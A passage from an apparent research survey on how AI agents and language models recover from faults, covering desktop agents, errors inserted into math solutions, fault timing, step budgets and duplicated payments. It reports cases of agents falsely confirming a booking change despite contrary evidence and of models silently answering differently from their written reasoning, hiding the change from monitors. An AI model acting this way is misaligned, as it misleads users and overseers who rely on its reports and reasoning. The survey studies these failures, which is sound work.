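3. The screen shows the File menu. The agent looks there for an "Install from VSIX" option, which is not in that menu.
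4. It gives up the plan to install the extension and uses the File menu to open the VSIX file as if it were an ordinary document.

The agent could still have recovered at the third step, probably by closing the menu, since it had already opened the right view. Instead, it treated the menu as the correct place to be and changed its plan to fit the menu's options.

An agent can also miss an error that is visible on the screen. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, EvoCUA tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text never arrived and the terminal showed an empty prompt. The agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps.

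### Comparing planted errors with agents' own errors

Two models were tested both on returning to a target state and on completing tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, without guidance, returned to the target state in 7% to 12% of Bang and colleagues' OSWorld samples, and completed 34.2% of GUI-RobustEval's tasks starting one step after an error. EvoCUA-32B returned in 1% to 2% of samples and completed 2.3% to 6.4% of Hu and colleagues' workflows.

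Both models therefore have higher rates on errors that agents made themselves, but this does not show that such errors are easier to repair. Bang and colleagues count only a return to an earlier state, whereas the other two studies also count an agent that finishes another way without undoing the mistake. Bang and colleagues also took their samples from tasks that the agent had solved, while Hu and colleagues took theirs from workflows that it had failed. This difference should favour the planted errors.

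The planted errors are also much easier to see, because the second agent had to change the screen completely. The low unguided return rates are therefore weak evidence about whether agents notice mistakes. In CUA-Recovery, most of the difficulty lies in finding the error and everything it has affected, and the agent isn't given a screenshot of the correct state to return to.

Rates of return to a valid state look much higher when the agent decides when to backtrack. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold that stores earlier states and lets a desktop agent return to them. The agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts reached a valid state, after an average of 2.7 steps. The 65.5% rate excludes errors that the agent never noticed.

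## Wrong steps inserted into mathematical reasoning

Agents write out reasoning between actions, and that reasoning can be wrong even when every tool works. Researchers study this by inserting errors into written solutions to mathematics problems. The models in these tests have no tools, files or web pages, so they aren't agents in the full sense. They have only the text and their own ability to calculate to help them correct an error.

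### How the test works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Researchers can therefore stop a solution partway, change a number or a step, and have the model continue from the altered text. They then compare the final answer with the known answer. Most of these studies use GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems.

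*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gives examples of three outcomes. In one problem, a boy has 42 + 14 = 56 buttons and gives half away. The researchers changed 56 to 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, a girl has 40 − 7 = 33 dollars, and the researchers changed 33 to 89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the "typo" and recalculated. Mistral Large also recalculated, but without identifying the wrong number.

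Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in correct GSM8K solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. The model silently bypassed the error in 94.5% of its continuations (silent bypass), corrected it openly in 1.6% (self-correction) and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.9% (error propagation). On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it carried the error through in 40.9%. Jia and Mu note that agents face the same situation when a wrong step comes from a tool, a retrieved document or another agent.

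The share of wrong answers is a firm result, but the split between silent and open correction is not. A language model classified how each continuation had reached the right answer. Across four versions of its instructions, the share of silent bypasses among the same continuations ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators read many of the continuations labeled as open corrections as silent ones.

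Results also depend on where the altered text stops. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small models answered 95% and 99% of problems correctly when corrupted reasoning ended in a correct answer line, but 40% and 35% when correct reasoning ended in a wrong one. If the altered text still contains the answer, the test mostly measures copying.

### Copying, calculation and propagated errors

In an early study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) explain why some inserted errors are much easier to correct than others. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of school word problems. They used only problems that the model had solved with valid reasoning, so their figures are conditional recovery rates. They raised or lowered a number in that reasoning by one to three, deleted everything after it and let the model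 continue. They checked by hand that each altered number mattered to the answer.

With GPT-4, they compared three kinds of error:

- A **copying error** changes a number that appears correctly earlier on. The question says that each acre produces 5 tons of grapes, and the solution says 7.
- A **calculation error** changes a result where it first appears, so that 60 ÷ 4 gives 16.
- A **propagated calculation error** changes a result in two places, so that the text seems to agree with itself.

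The table shows how often GPT-4 still reached the right answer, in percent.

| Problem set | Copying error | Calculation error | Propagated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| ASDiv | 97.5 | 74.3 | 52.7 |
| SVAMP | 97.7 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| GSM8K | 95.0 | 78.6 | 26.5 |

Yee and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much evidence of the right value remains in the text. After a copying error, the model can look the number up again. After a calculation error, the right value appears nowhere, but the model can redo the calculation. A propagated error adds evidence for the wrong value, because the text already contains a step that uses that value.

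Recovery from a propagated error can also be partial. In one problem, Samantha has $125 and Daisy has $50 more. The researchers changed Samantha's amount to $123 in both places it appeared. GPT-4 gave Daisy $173, then used the correct $125 for Samantha in the final sum but did not correct Daisy's amount, so it answered $398 instead of $400.

Models recovered more often from larger errors. On GSM8K, raising a number by 101 instead of 1 lifted recovery from 79% to 98% for GPT-4, from 68% to 90% for Claude 3 Opus and from 32% to 79% for Llama 3 70B. Replacing ten letters at random in the text before the error raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery on GSM8K from 70% to 99%, though almost none of these recoveries showed in the model's text. The researchers think visible damage makes further mistakes seem likely.

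Yee and colleagues sorted the recoveries by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the model named the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value immediately after the error, and unfaithful if the answer was right but the text didn't support it. After calculation errors on GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered faithfully in 52% of all runs and unfaithfully in 27%. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 3% and 66%. Propagated errors sharply reduced GPT-4's faithful recoveries on every problem set, but its unfaithful recoveries rose on ASDiv and SVAMP. Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery.

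### Continuing an altered solution without a second look

Earlier research on self-correction often used a separate prompt that told the model to review its work. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, asked whether models correct errors within one uninterrupted answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model writes the first 100 tokens of its solution.
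2. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, inserts one error that should lead to a wrong answer, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5".
3. The tested model continues from the altered opening.
4. Llama 3.1 405B compares the final answer with the correct one.

In a second version, every model continues from the same altered openings, which Llama 3.1 405B wrote. The table gives the percentage of all problems that each model solves, including those it fails in a clean run. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models.

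| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, own opening | GSM8K, shared opening | MATH-500, clean | MATH-500, own opening | MATH-500, shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
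| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

With its own altered openings, DeepSeek-R1 had a fault gap of 7 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH-500. The other models lost 29 to 79 points on GSM8K and 23 to 41 on MATH-500.

QwQ's lead over the ordinary models depended on who wrote the opening. On GSM8K, it solved 66.4% of problems from its own altered openings but only 24.0% from the shared ones, well below Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. On MATH-500, those two models matched QwQ on shared openings and came within ten points of it on QwQ's own openings. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ started its usual self-checking only when the opening resembled its own style. They conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that ordinary models already have. The two large ordinary models' results fit this conclusion,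 but the three smallest models mostly failed on GSM8K.

Sometimes an inserted error leads to an impossible result, and the model notices. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 apartments each, and three quarters of them are occupied. The altered opening of the solution used 6 apartments per floor, for a total of 90. Llama 3.3 70B calculated from this that 67.5 apartments were occupied. It remarked that half an apartment is impossible, went back to the question, found the 8 and reached the right answer. It might not have checked if the altered number had led to a whole number of occupied apartments.

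Gemma 2 27B solved 12% of GSM8K problems from its altered openings here, whereas Jia and Mu's smaller Gemma model recovered in 96% of continuations on the same dataset. Jia and Mu count only solved problems, but this explains very little of the gap. Silver and colleagues' inserted errors usually carry through the next calculation, as in the apartment example, where 6 per floor had already become a total of 90. These are close to the propagated errors that were hardest for GPT-4. Jia and Mu change one step without carrying the error further, and some of their altered numbers may not have affected the answer.

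Many newer models lose little accuracy when a school math solution contains a single wrong equation. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave models partial solutions to 100 GSM8K problems to complete, either correct or with one wrong equation. With the wrong equation, accuracy fell from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 99% to 96% for Qwen3-235B, and rose by a point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%. GSM8K is now so easy for leading models that these results are weak evidence of how they would handle an error in a long and difficult argument.

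### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they write an answer for the user, so researchers can score the two parts separately. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The distilled models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they are much weaker than the DeepSeek-R1 that Silver and colleagues tested.

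For each problem, GPT-5 wrote a short opening that ended in an error such as 3 + 4 = 6. The researchers put this opening at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the distilled R1 models gave a correct final answer after their thinking had reached a wrong one in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases. On MATH-500, they gave a correct answer after wrong thinking in 41% to 59% of cases.

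Qwen3-4B behaved differently. It corrected the error in its thinking in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. In another 20.1% and 10.8%, the final answer was right although the thinking was not. (A table in the same paper gives 5.8% for MATH-500.)

In one example, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The altered thinking contains the wrong sum 3 + 4 = 6, so the 32-billion-parameter model calculates that 10 eggs remain and concludes that she earns $20. In its answer to the user, the model then adds 3 and 4 to get 7, calculates that 9 eggs remain and gives the correct $18, without mentioning that the thinking had reached a different result.

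Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. The answer includes the correct calculation but no mention that the result changed. A user who reads only the answer sees nothing wrong, and someone who monitors only the thinking would expect the answer to be $20.

### Repair, a fresh solution or a remembered answer

A right answer after wrong reasoning has at least three possible explanations. The model may have noticed the error internally and corrected it. It may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. Or it may have remembered the answer, since GSM8K and MATH-500 have been public for years and training data probably includes them.

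Phan and colleagues varied their experiment to test the last two. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly after wrong thinking.

| Model | Standard test | Question removed | Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | Thinking ended at the error | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 80.5 | 48.7 |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 55.1 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
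| R1 distilled, 14B | 77.4 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 74.0 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 | 71.6 |

Memory is the weakest explanation for the recoveries. For the last column, GPT-5 rewrote each problem with new names and numbers, so no model could have seen the answer. The rates stayed similar for the two larger models and rose for the two smaller ones. The models could still have remembered the method, because the rewritten problems need the same steps. Silver and colleagues' results also count against memory. Most of their models recovered about as often on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, as on the matching originals. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with 80% on GSM-Symbolic and 90% on the originals. That difference could be chance if each set had only about 100 problems, as the rounded figures suggest.

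It is much harder to rule out that the models solved the problem from scratch. Phan and colleagues removed the question so that the model had only the faulty thinking to work from, and the distilled R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. They conclude that the models weren't simply bypassing the thinking. But the thinking usually restates the facts of the problem. In the duck example, it lists 16 eggs, 3 for breakfast, 4 for baking and a price of $2, which is everything the model needs to start again. The forced opening phrase lowered recovery by 11 to 24 points for these models, which suggests that at least some recoveries came from setting the thinking aside.

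The result when thinking ended at the error is also consistent with the model solving the problem afresh. Qwen3-4B answered 62.8% (42.7 + 20.1) of GSM8K problems correctly in the standard test, but 80.5% when the researchers ended its thinking straight after the error, so further thinking lowered its accuracy overall. On MATH-500, ending the thinking there reduced its accuracy from about 90% to 8.4%. A small model can probably solve a school problem afresh within a short answer, but not a competition problem.

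The best evidence for silent repair comes from the models' internal activations. Phan and colleagues averaged these activations over the final answer, then subtracted the average for clean runs from the average for recovered runs. Adding this difference to a model's activations while it worked made it better at finding mistakes in other solutions, by about 5 points on one benchmark, and subtracting it made the model worse. They also trained a simple classifier that could tell recovered runs from unrecovered ones well. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because recovered runs contain a correct answer and unrecovered runs a wrong one, so their activations should differ whether the model repaired the error or started again.

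Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that a classifier could use a model's internal activations to separate right from wrong reasoning. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models rated their own confidence out of 5, they gave wrong reasoning 4.55 on average and correct reasoning 4.87. But four attempts to use the internal signal to correct the errors failed, including one that adjusted the activations much as Phan and colleagues did.

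Whichever explanation is right, the written steps didn't produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats silent corrections as evidence of this, because following the steps literally would have led to a different result. In a mathematics test, this doesn't affect the score as long as the final answer is right. But an agent may act on a wrong intermediate result, for example by ordering packaging for 10 eggs, before it would have corrected the number.

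### Errors that the models made themselves

Inserted errors are convenient, but models may rarely make similar mistakes. Yee and colleagues collected 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written on its own, and only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through the text. Other work uses artificial errors for both training and testing. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), for example, measures recovery on 100 problems that begin with a flawed step.

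In Phan and colleagues' clean GSM8K runs, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking 17.5% of the time. In 1.9% of all clean runs, it reached a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer, so it recovered from about one in nine of its own errors. The other three models recovered from 5% to 9% of theirs on this dataset. These rates are likely lower than those for inserted slips because inserted slips affect problems the model can usually solve, whereas a model's own errors often appear on problems that are too hard for it. High recovery from inserted arithmetic errors is therefore weak evidence that a model will often correct its own.

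Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, studied errors of this second kind. He had four small models without reasoning training attempt each problem eight times, and used only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, given a reference solution, located the first wrong step in each failed solution. Theron cut the solution off right after that step and let the model continue under different conditions.

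In the baseline condition, the model continued with nothing added. In another condition, a line after the wrong step gave the model's confidence in its work as 10%, as if the model had written it. In the most direct condition, the text continued "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", with the number of the actual wrong step. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer. The last column, calculated from Theron's counts, gives the share of the original attempts that reached it.

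| Model | Nothing added | 10% confidence | Error pointed out | Original attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 42 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 60 |

Theron summarises the correction rate as below 40% even when the models have the error's location. That holds for three of the models. Phi-4 reached 43.0%, or 42.5% with an extra instruction to re-examine doubtful steps, but these figures come from only 25 problems and have wide margins of error.

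All four models solved these problems more often in their original attempts than after being told which step was wrong. The comparison is rough, because harder problems supply more of the faulty solutions, but it suggests that a model would often do better to delete its work and start again than to continue from a flagged error. A wrong step left in the text seems to influence what follows even after it has been flagged. Some of the shortfall may come from the judge, which found the exact step in 85 of 100 test cases, so the warning sometimes named a different step.

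The models gave almost no sign of noticing the errors by themselves. Theron had them state their confidence after every step, and their average confidence at the first wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%. Lowering the stated confidence from outside helped, but it also did harm when the step was correct. Compared with a line stating 95% confidence, the line stating 10% cut the share of correct solutions that stayed correct by 3.5 to 18 points. When the models were also told to re-examine doubtful steps, Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 76.2% to 53.4%. Theron calculates that at least 59% of a checker's warnings would have to be right for them to do this model more good than harm.

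## When in a run the fault strikes

Suppose an airline's booking tool returns a success message for a flight change it didn't make. This may happen on the agent's second call or its twelfth. The agent may see the reservation record that contradicts the message immediately, or only after telling the customer that the change went through. If the change cost money, the airline may already have charged the customer's card.

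Researchers use "timing" to refer to the point in the run when the fault is injected, the delay before evidence against the fault appears, and whether an outside change has already taken effect. These affect recovery in different ways, and an experiment that changes one often changes another.

### The step at which the fault enters

Many studies inject faults at random points in a run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a program that triggers a fault on each tool call with a default probability of 20%. In the published code, it retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent gets an error on only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes 5 calls then gets an error in about 10% of its runs, and one that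 makes 30 calls in about 47%. The errors occur mostly in long runs, which tend to come from harder tasks, so the overall success rate can't show whether an early fault does more harm than a late one.

AgentChaos, a fault-injection toolkit, controls when in a run a fault strikes. It injects faults into the language model's replies rather than the tools' results. To do this, it intercepts the traffic between an agent system and its model, then replaces a reply with an error, cuts it short or garbles it. The project's web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists four schedules for these faults: once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls. Nine more configurations vary the fault's position in the run.

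The developers tested five systems, most of which divide the work among several model roles. MapCoder is a pipeline in which one role plans, another writes the code and a third debugs it. Pipelines were the most sensitive to when the fault occurred, and a single early fault lowered the share of problems solved by up to 83.87 percentage points. If the planner's reply is cut to 30% of its length, the coder has to work from a fragment, and the pipeline may never return to the planner. A system that runs its code and queries the model again after a failure has more chances to recover.

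The 83.87-point figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical early fault. It is also hard to reconcile with the project's maximum of 62.39 points when faults hit every call. One fault should not do more harm than the same fault on every call, so the two maxima probably average over different sets of faults. MapCoder's weakness is better established. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it lost an average of 46 to 49 points across all fault configurations with each of four models, while the other three systems tested lost 15 to 24. Only MapCoder's last place is the same with all four models in the developers' figures, although they describe the whole ranking as identical. The debating system MAD, for example, lost more than AutoGen and EvoMAC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than both with GPT-5.2.

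Agents that work in a single loop may be most vulnerable in the middle of a run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, divided runs into early, middle and late stages and disturbed one stage at a time, in tasks with tools and a simulated user. A language model wrote the disturbances, such as misleading tool results and contradictory requests, using a prompt tuned to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent while leaving the task solvable. For most of the models tested, from the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat families, a disturbance in the middle lowered success more than an early or late one.

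Wang and colleagues suggest that agents reason cautiously at the start, when they know little, and have few choices left at the end. They suggest that in the middle, agents act more confidently on what they have gathered and accept false information as reliable. Another of their measurements, the models' uncertainty about their next words, fits this explanation poorly. It fell over the course of undisturbed runs, but when tool results were disturbed, it stayed fairly high from the middle to the end. An agent that trusted the false results should have remained confident. A simpler possibility is that later steps depend most on the results that arrive in the middle.

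The kind of help that works also depends on when the mistake happens. *AndroidFlux* (2026) sorts 312 runs by phone-operating agents according to how many steps the agent had taken before its mistake. Letting the agent try again from the moment before the mistake raised success by 8.76 points after early mistakes and 3.41 points after late ones. Leaving the mistake in place and giving the agent one correct action barely changed success after early mistakes but raised it by 5.86 points after late ones. The researchers' explanation is that after a long history, the agent needs the right action more than another chance to reason. However, early and late mistakes come from different runs and probably differ in more than the length of the history.

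A simple model helps to separate these effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$ and fails with probability $b$. If a researcher plants an error with $n$ steps left, and no new errors occur, the probability that the agent has repaired it by the end is

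$$\frac{r}{r+b}\left(1-(1-r-b)^n\right).$$

With the paper's illustrative value of $b = 0.05$ and an assumed $r = 0.10$, this gives a recovery rate of 66% when 30 steps remain after the error and 37% when 5 remain. A late error leaves less time for repair, but also less time for the run to fail. When 5 steps remain, 19% of runs fail and 44% end still contaminated, so the measured effect of timing depends on how a study scores that 44%.

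The model assumes that $r$ stays constant, which is doubtful. The same paper cites results for the coding agent SWE-agent with GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder edits are more likely to fail at first, which would explain some of the difference. Studies seldom measure $r$ itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a final pass-or-fail label does not record when a run became unrecoverable.

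### How a step limit penalises late faults

A limit on the number of steps can make late faults look harder to recover from, even if the agent handles every fault equally well. For example, a hypothetical agent needs 12 calls to finish a task in a clean run, under a limit of 15. When a call goes wrong, the agent needs 5 extra calls to recover, wherever in the run this happens.

If a study counts a completed repair as a recovery, a run with a fault at call $k$ needs $k + 5$ calls. With a limit of 15 calls, the agent recovers from every fault up to call 10 and runs out of calls when the fault comes at call 11 or 12. The recovery rate falls from 100% to 0% between calls 10 and 11, although the agent is no worse at repairs. If the study counts only finished tasks, every faulted run needs 12 + 5 = 17 calls, and the recovery rate is zero wherever the fault occurs. An agent that restarts the task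 instead of repairing it needs $k + 12$ calls and finishes only if the fault comes in the first three calls.

| Fault at call | Calls left | Repair completed | Task finished after the repair | Task finished by starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | Yes, at call 7 | No, needs 17 | Yes, at call 14 |
| 6 | 9 | Yes, at call 11 | No, needs 17 | No, needs 18 |
| 11 | 4 | No, needs 16 | No, needs 17 | No, needs 23 |

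With a limit of 24 calls, every entry in the table would be a yes. Starting the allowance at the fault also removes the penalty on late faults, but it can penalize early faults, because more of the task remains after them. A generous allowance, such as the 100 extra steps in Hu and colleagues' desktop tests, avoids both penalties.

Fixed budgets have this effect even without injected faults. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests models as personal assistants over many simulated days, with a budget of 46 direct record inspections. In all 120 runs that the researchers checked, the model had used up this budget by days 31 to 39. Gemini succeeded on 8 of the 112 tasks (7%) that appeared after its first refused lookup, compared with 169 of the other 464 (36%).

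Some harnesses limit errors instead of steps. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), which studies models with compressed weights, describes a customer-service agent that repeatedly called tools it didn't have. The harness ended the run at the tenth error and scored it zero. Under such a rule, a fault injected late may reach an agent that has already made most of the errors it is allowed.

### Stopping and resuming a task

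An interruption is a fault that leaves the work so far intact. *ContinuityBench* first runs a task without interruption, then interrupts further runs at controlled points and has the agent resume from the live state of the environment. The tasks come from three existing benchmarks covering customer service, simulated personal apps and command-line work. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the interruptions lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%, a relative drop of about a third. That average pools the interruption points, so it does not show whether early or late interruptions lower success more.

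*ContinuityBench* introduces no errors of its own and still finds a loss of 13.7 points. Taking over a half-done job may therefore account for a good part of the gap in *SWE-Residual*, where coding agents inherited another agent's faulty work. The two papers use different tasks and models, however.

The researchers also varied whether the resuming agent received no earlier context, a structured summary, or the summary plus the full history of actions. The summary alone did better than the summary with the history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would win at least 11 of the 18 comparisons about 24% of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that adding the history does harm. The result still counts against the assumption that more context always helps, because the agents with the history also had the summary.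 Letta's earlier handoff experiment gives similar evidence.

### When evidence against the fault appears

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work the agent builds on it. The path to recovery can also get longer. Bang and colleagues varied this recovery distance in their desktop tests.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) sets the delay before recovery in advance. At a chosen point, the agent is shown an outdated or empty view of its environment, while the environment itself stays the same. After a fixed number of actions, which the paper calls the recovery delay, the agent refreshes its view or reconsiders its plan. The researchers compare this with a run that continues from the same state without that step, and count the runs that the step rescued and the runs it harmed.

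Other designs vary the delay together with another factor. *ParaRecover* (2026), which tests agents that call several tools at once, has one level for errors in the latest round of calls and a harder level for errors that have spread over several rounds. The harder level also includes further errors injected into trajectories that were already wrong, so a lower score at that level could come from the age of the errors or from their number.

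In ordinary runs, the agent largely determines when it sees evidence of a fault, because it chooses what to look up. *SSCBench* measures the effects of this timing. In one of its cases, a customer asks to change a reservation, and the tool reports success but changes nothing. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then reads the unchanged reservation. In another, it makes the same false claim after reading the unchanged reservation, so it already had evidence against the claim.

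The researchers record the step $T_E$ at which the agent has seen enough to refute the false information, and the step $T_S$ at which it first uses the affected fact. The evidence is timely if $T_E < T_S$, late if $T_S < T_E < \infty$, and absent if it never arrives ($T_E = \infty$). They include a case only if ordinary tool calls could have exposed the error before its first use.

Five agent configurations faced the false confirmation, and the main analysis includes 141 runs. In 101 of them (72%), the agent relied on the false report. Evidence against the report arrived in time in 17 of these runs, late in 27 and never in 57. Only the 17 runs where it arrived in time, 12% of the 141, support the conclusion that agents ignore contrary evidence.

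The agents differed sharply in when they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence before it first used the report in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the false report in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never obtained the evidence in its 30 runs and relied on the report every time. GPT-5.6 Terra obtained the evidence too late in 20 of 25 runs and also relied on the report every time. These differences depend partly on the interface. Removing a cue to read the reservation back reduced the runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to none, and increased the runs that relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

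Agents don't always use the evidence they have. In another fault, the tool changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. The contradiction was visible from the start, yet agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. When the tool gave the wrong payment type for a booking, again with the correcting information beside it, agents relied on the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

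When a fault swapped the option on an ordered item, agents relied on the wrong option in 15 of 25 runs with timely evidence and in 32 of 33 with late evidence. The comparison is only descriptive, because the agents that looked early may also have been more careful.

After the false confirmations, 26 of the 27 agents that got the evidence late no longer stood by the claim at the end of the run. Of the 17 that had the evidence in time and made the claim anyway, 14 still stood by it. A study that scores only the final message could count the 26 as recovered, even though they had already acted on the error or passed it on.

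### Whether a change has already taken effect

A call that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, can fail before the change begins, partway through it, or after it is complete but before the confirmation arrives. The agent may see the same error in all three cases. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) note in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout alone does not show that an operation failed to take effect. Some errors, such as sending a message to the wrong person, cannot be undone once they happen.

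Sah and colleagues built *UndoBench* around these moments. In its example of a subscription renewal, the service takes the payment but the confirmation gets lost. A retry rule in the harness resends the call, and the service treats it as a new request and charges again. This time the confirmation arrives, so the agent reports one successful renewal.

Every faulted run in the main study has a lost confirmation of this kind. The study uses 12 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and cloud services, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each workflow was run with each model under two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, and each combination was repeated 20 times, giving 2,880 pairs of clean and faulted runs. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of the clean runs, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%.

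With the simplest method, which repeats a failed call up to three times, 53.33% of the faulted runs duplicated an effect. The rate depended almost entirely on the service called. In five workflows whose services had no protection against repeated calls, every run produced a duplicate. The subscription renewal produced duplicates in 60% of runs and a wire transfer in 35%. A database migration produced none because the database blocked repeated changes. A fixed rule, rather than the model, triggers the retries, so the 53.33% reflects how the rule and the services interact more than the agents' judgement.

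To compare the three moments, Sah and colleagues ran a further experiment with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on the four workflows where a fault could occur at any of the three. They added a method that checks whether a change has gone through before repeating the call. Two of the other methods build on plain retries. One attaches an idempotency key to each call, so that a service that supports keys can recognise a repeated request and not carry it out again. The other keeps a local log of the agent's changes but cannot look inside the service. The table gives conditional recovery rates in percent.

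| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.17 | 0.00 | 43.13 |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 77.42 | 0.00 | 45.98 |
| Retry with a local log | 76.68 | 0.00 | 45.57 |
| Check, then retry | 76.92 | 25.89 | 75.00 |

If a fault strikes before the change, a retry is safe because nothing has happened yet, and the four methods do about equally well. If it strikes after the change, a plain retry risks making the change twice, and checking before retrying raises recovery by about 30 points. Over all 12 workflows, these two models recovered with plain retries from 78.44% of faults before the change and 21.48% of faults after it. The difference is 57 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28 to 85 because there are so few workflows.

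Faults during the change are the hardest to recover from because they leave the work half done. All of the successes in that column come from one workflow, a cloud deployment, where the check found that the new service already existed and the run went on to redirect traffic to it. In the other three workflows, checking wasn't enough. For example, an interrupted change to a code repository left a lock file that blocked the next attempt, and the method had no step for removing it.

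Keys raised recovery by only 10.72 points in the main study, with a confidence interval that starts at zero. Only 3 of the 12 services supported them, and on those three the agents recovered every time. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services honour the keys, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered from 97.24% of lost confirmations without any duplicates. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid model replies before any tool call. The 97.24% recovery rate also means variation between runs explains little of the 22% shortfall for faults before the change. That shortfall was almost the same for every method the agents used, so it may come from a few workflows that fail regardless of method.

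The harness calculates each key from the task and the content of the call, so two identical calls within a task get the same key. If a customer wanted to send the same amount to the same person twice, the service would carry out only the first payment.

Preventing a duplicate also doesn't establish what happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this in the runtime, the program that carries out an agent's tool calls. He recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases, replayed them through several versions of the runtime, and interrupted the runtime with ten kinds of fault. He ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. No model runs during the trials, so the results apply to the runtime, not to an agent's decisions.

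The full version gives each action a fixed identity, relies on the target system to ignore repeats, and logs each action before sending it. After a crash, it checks the target's records to find out whether the action took effect, a step called reconciliation. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. With reconciliation switched off, there were still no repeated effects. But in all 100 trials where the crash came after the effect and before the runtime had recorded it, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened, so an agent could not truthfully tell a customer, for example, whether a payment had gone through.

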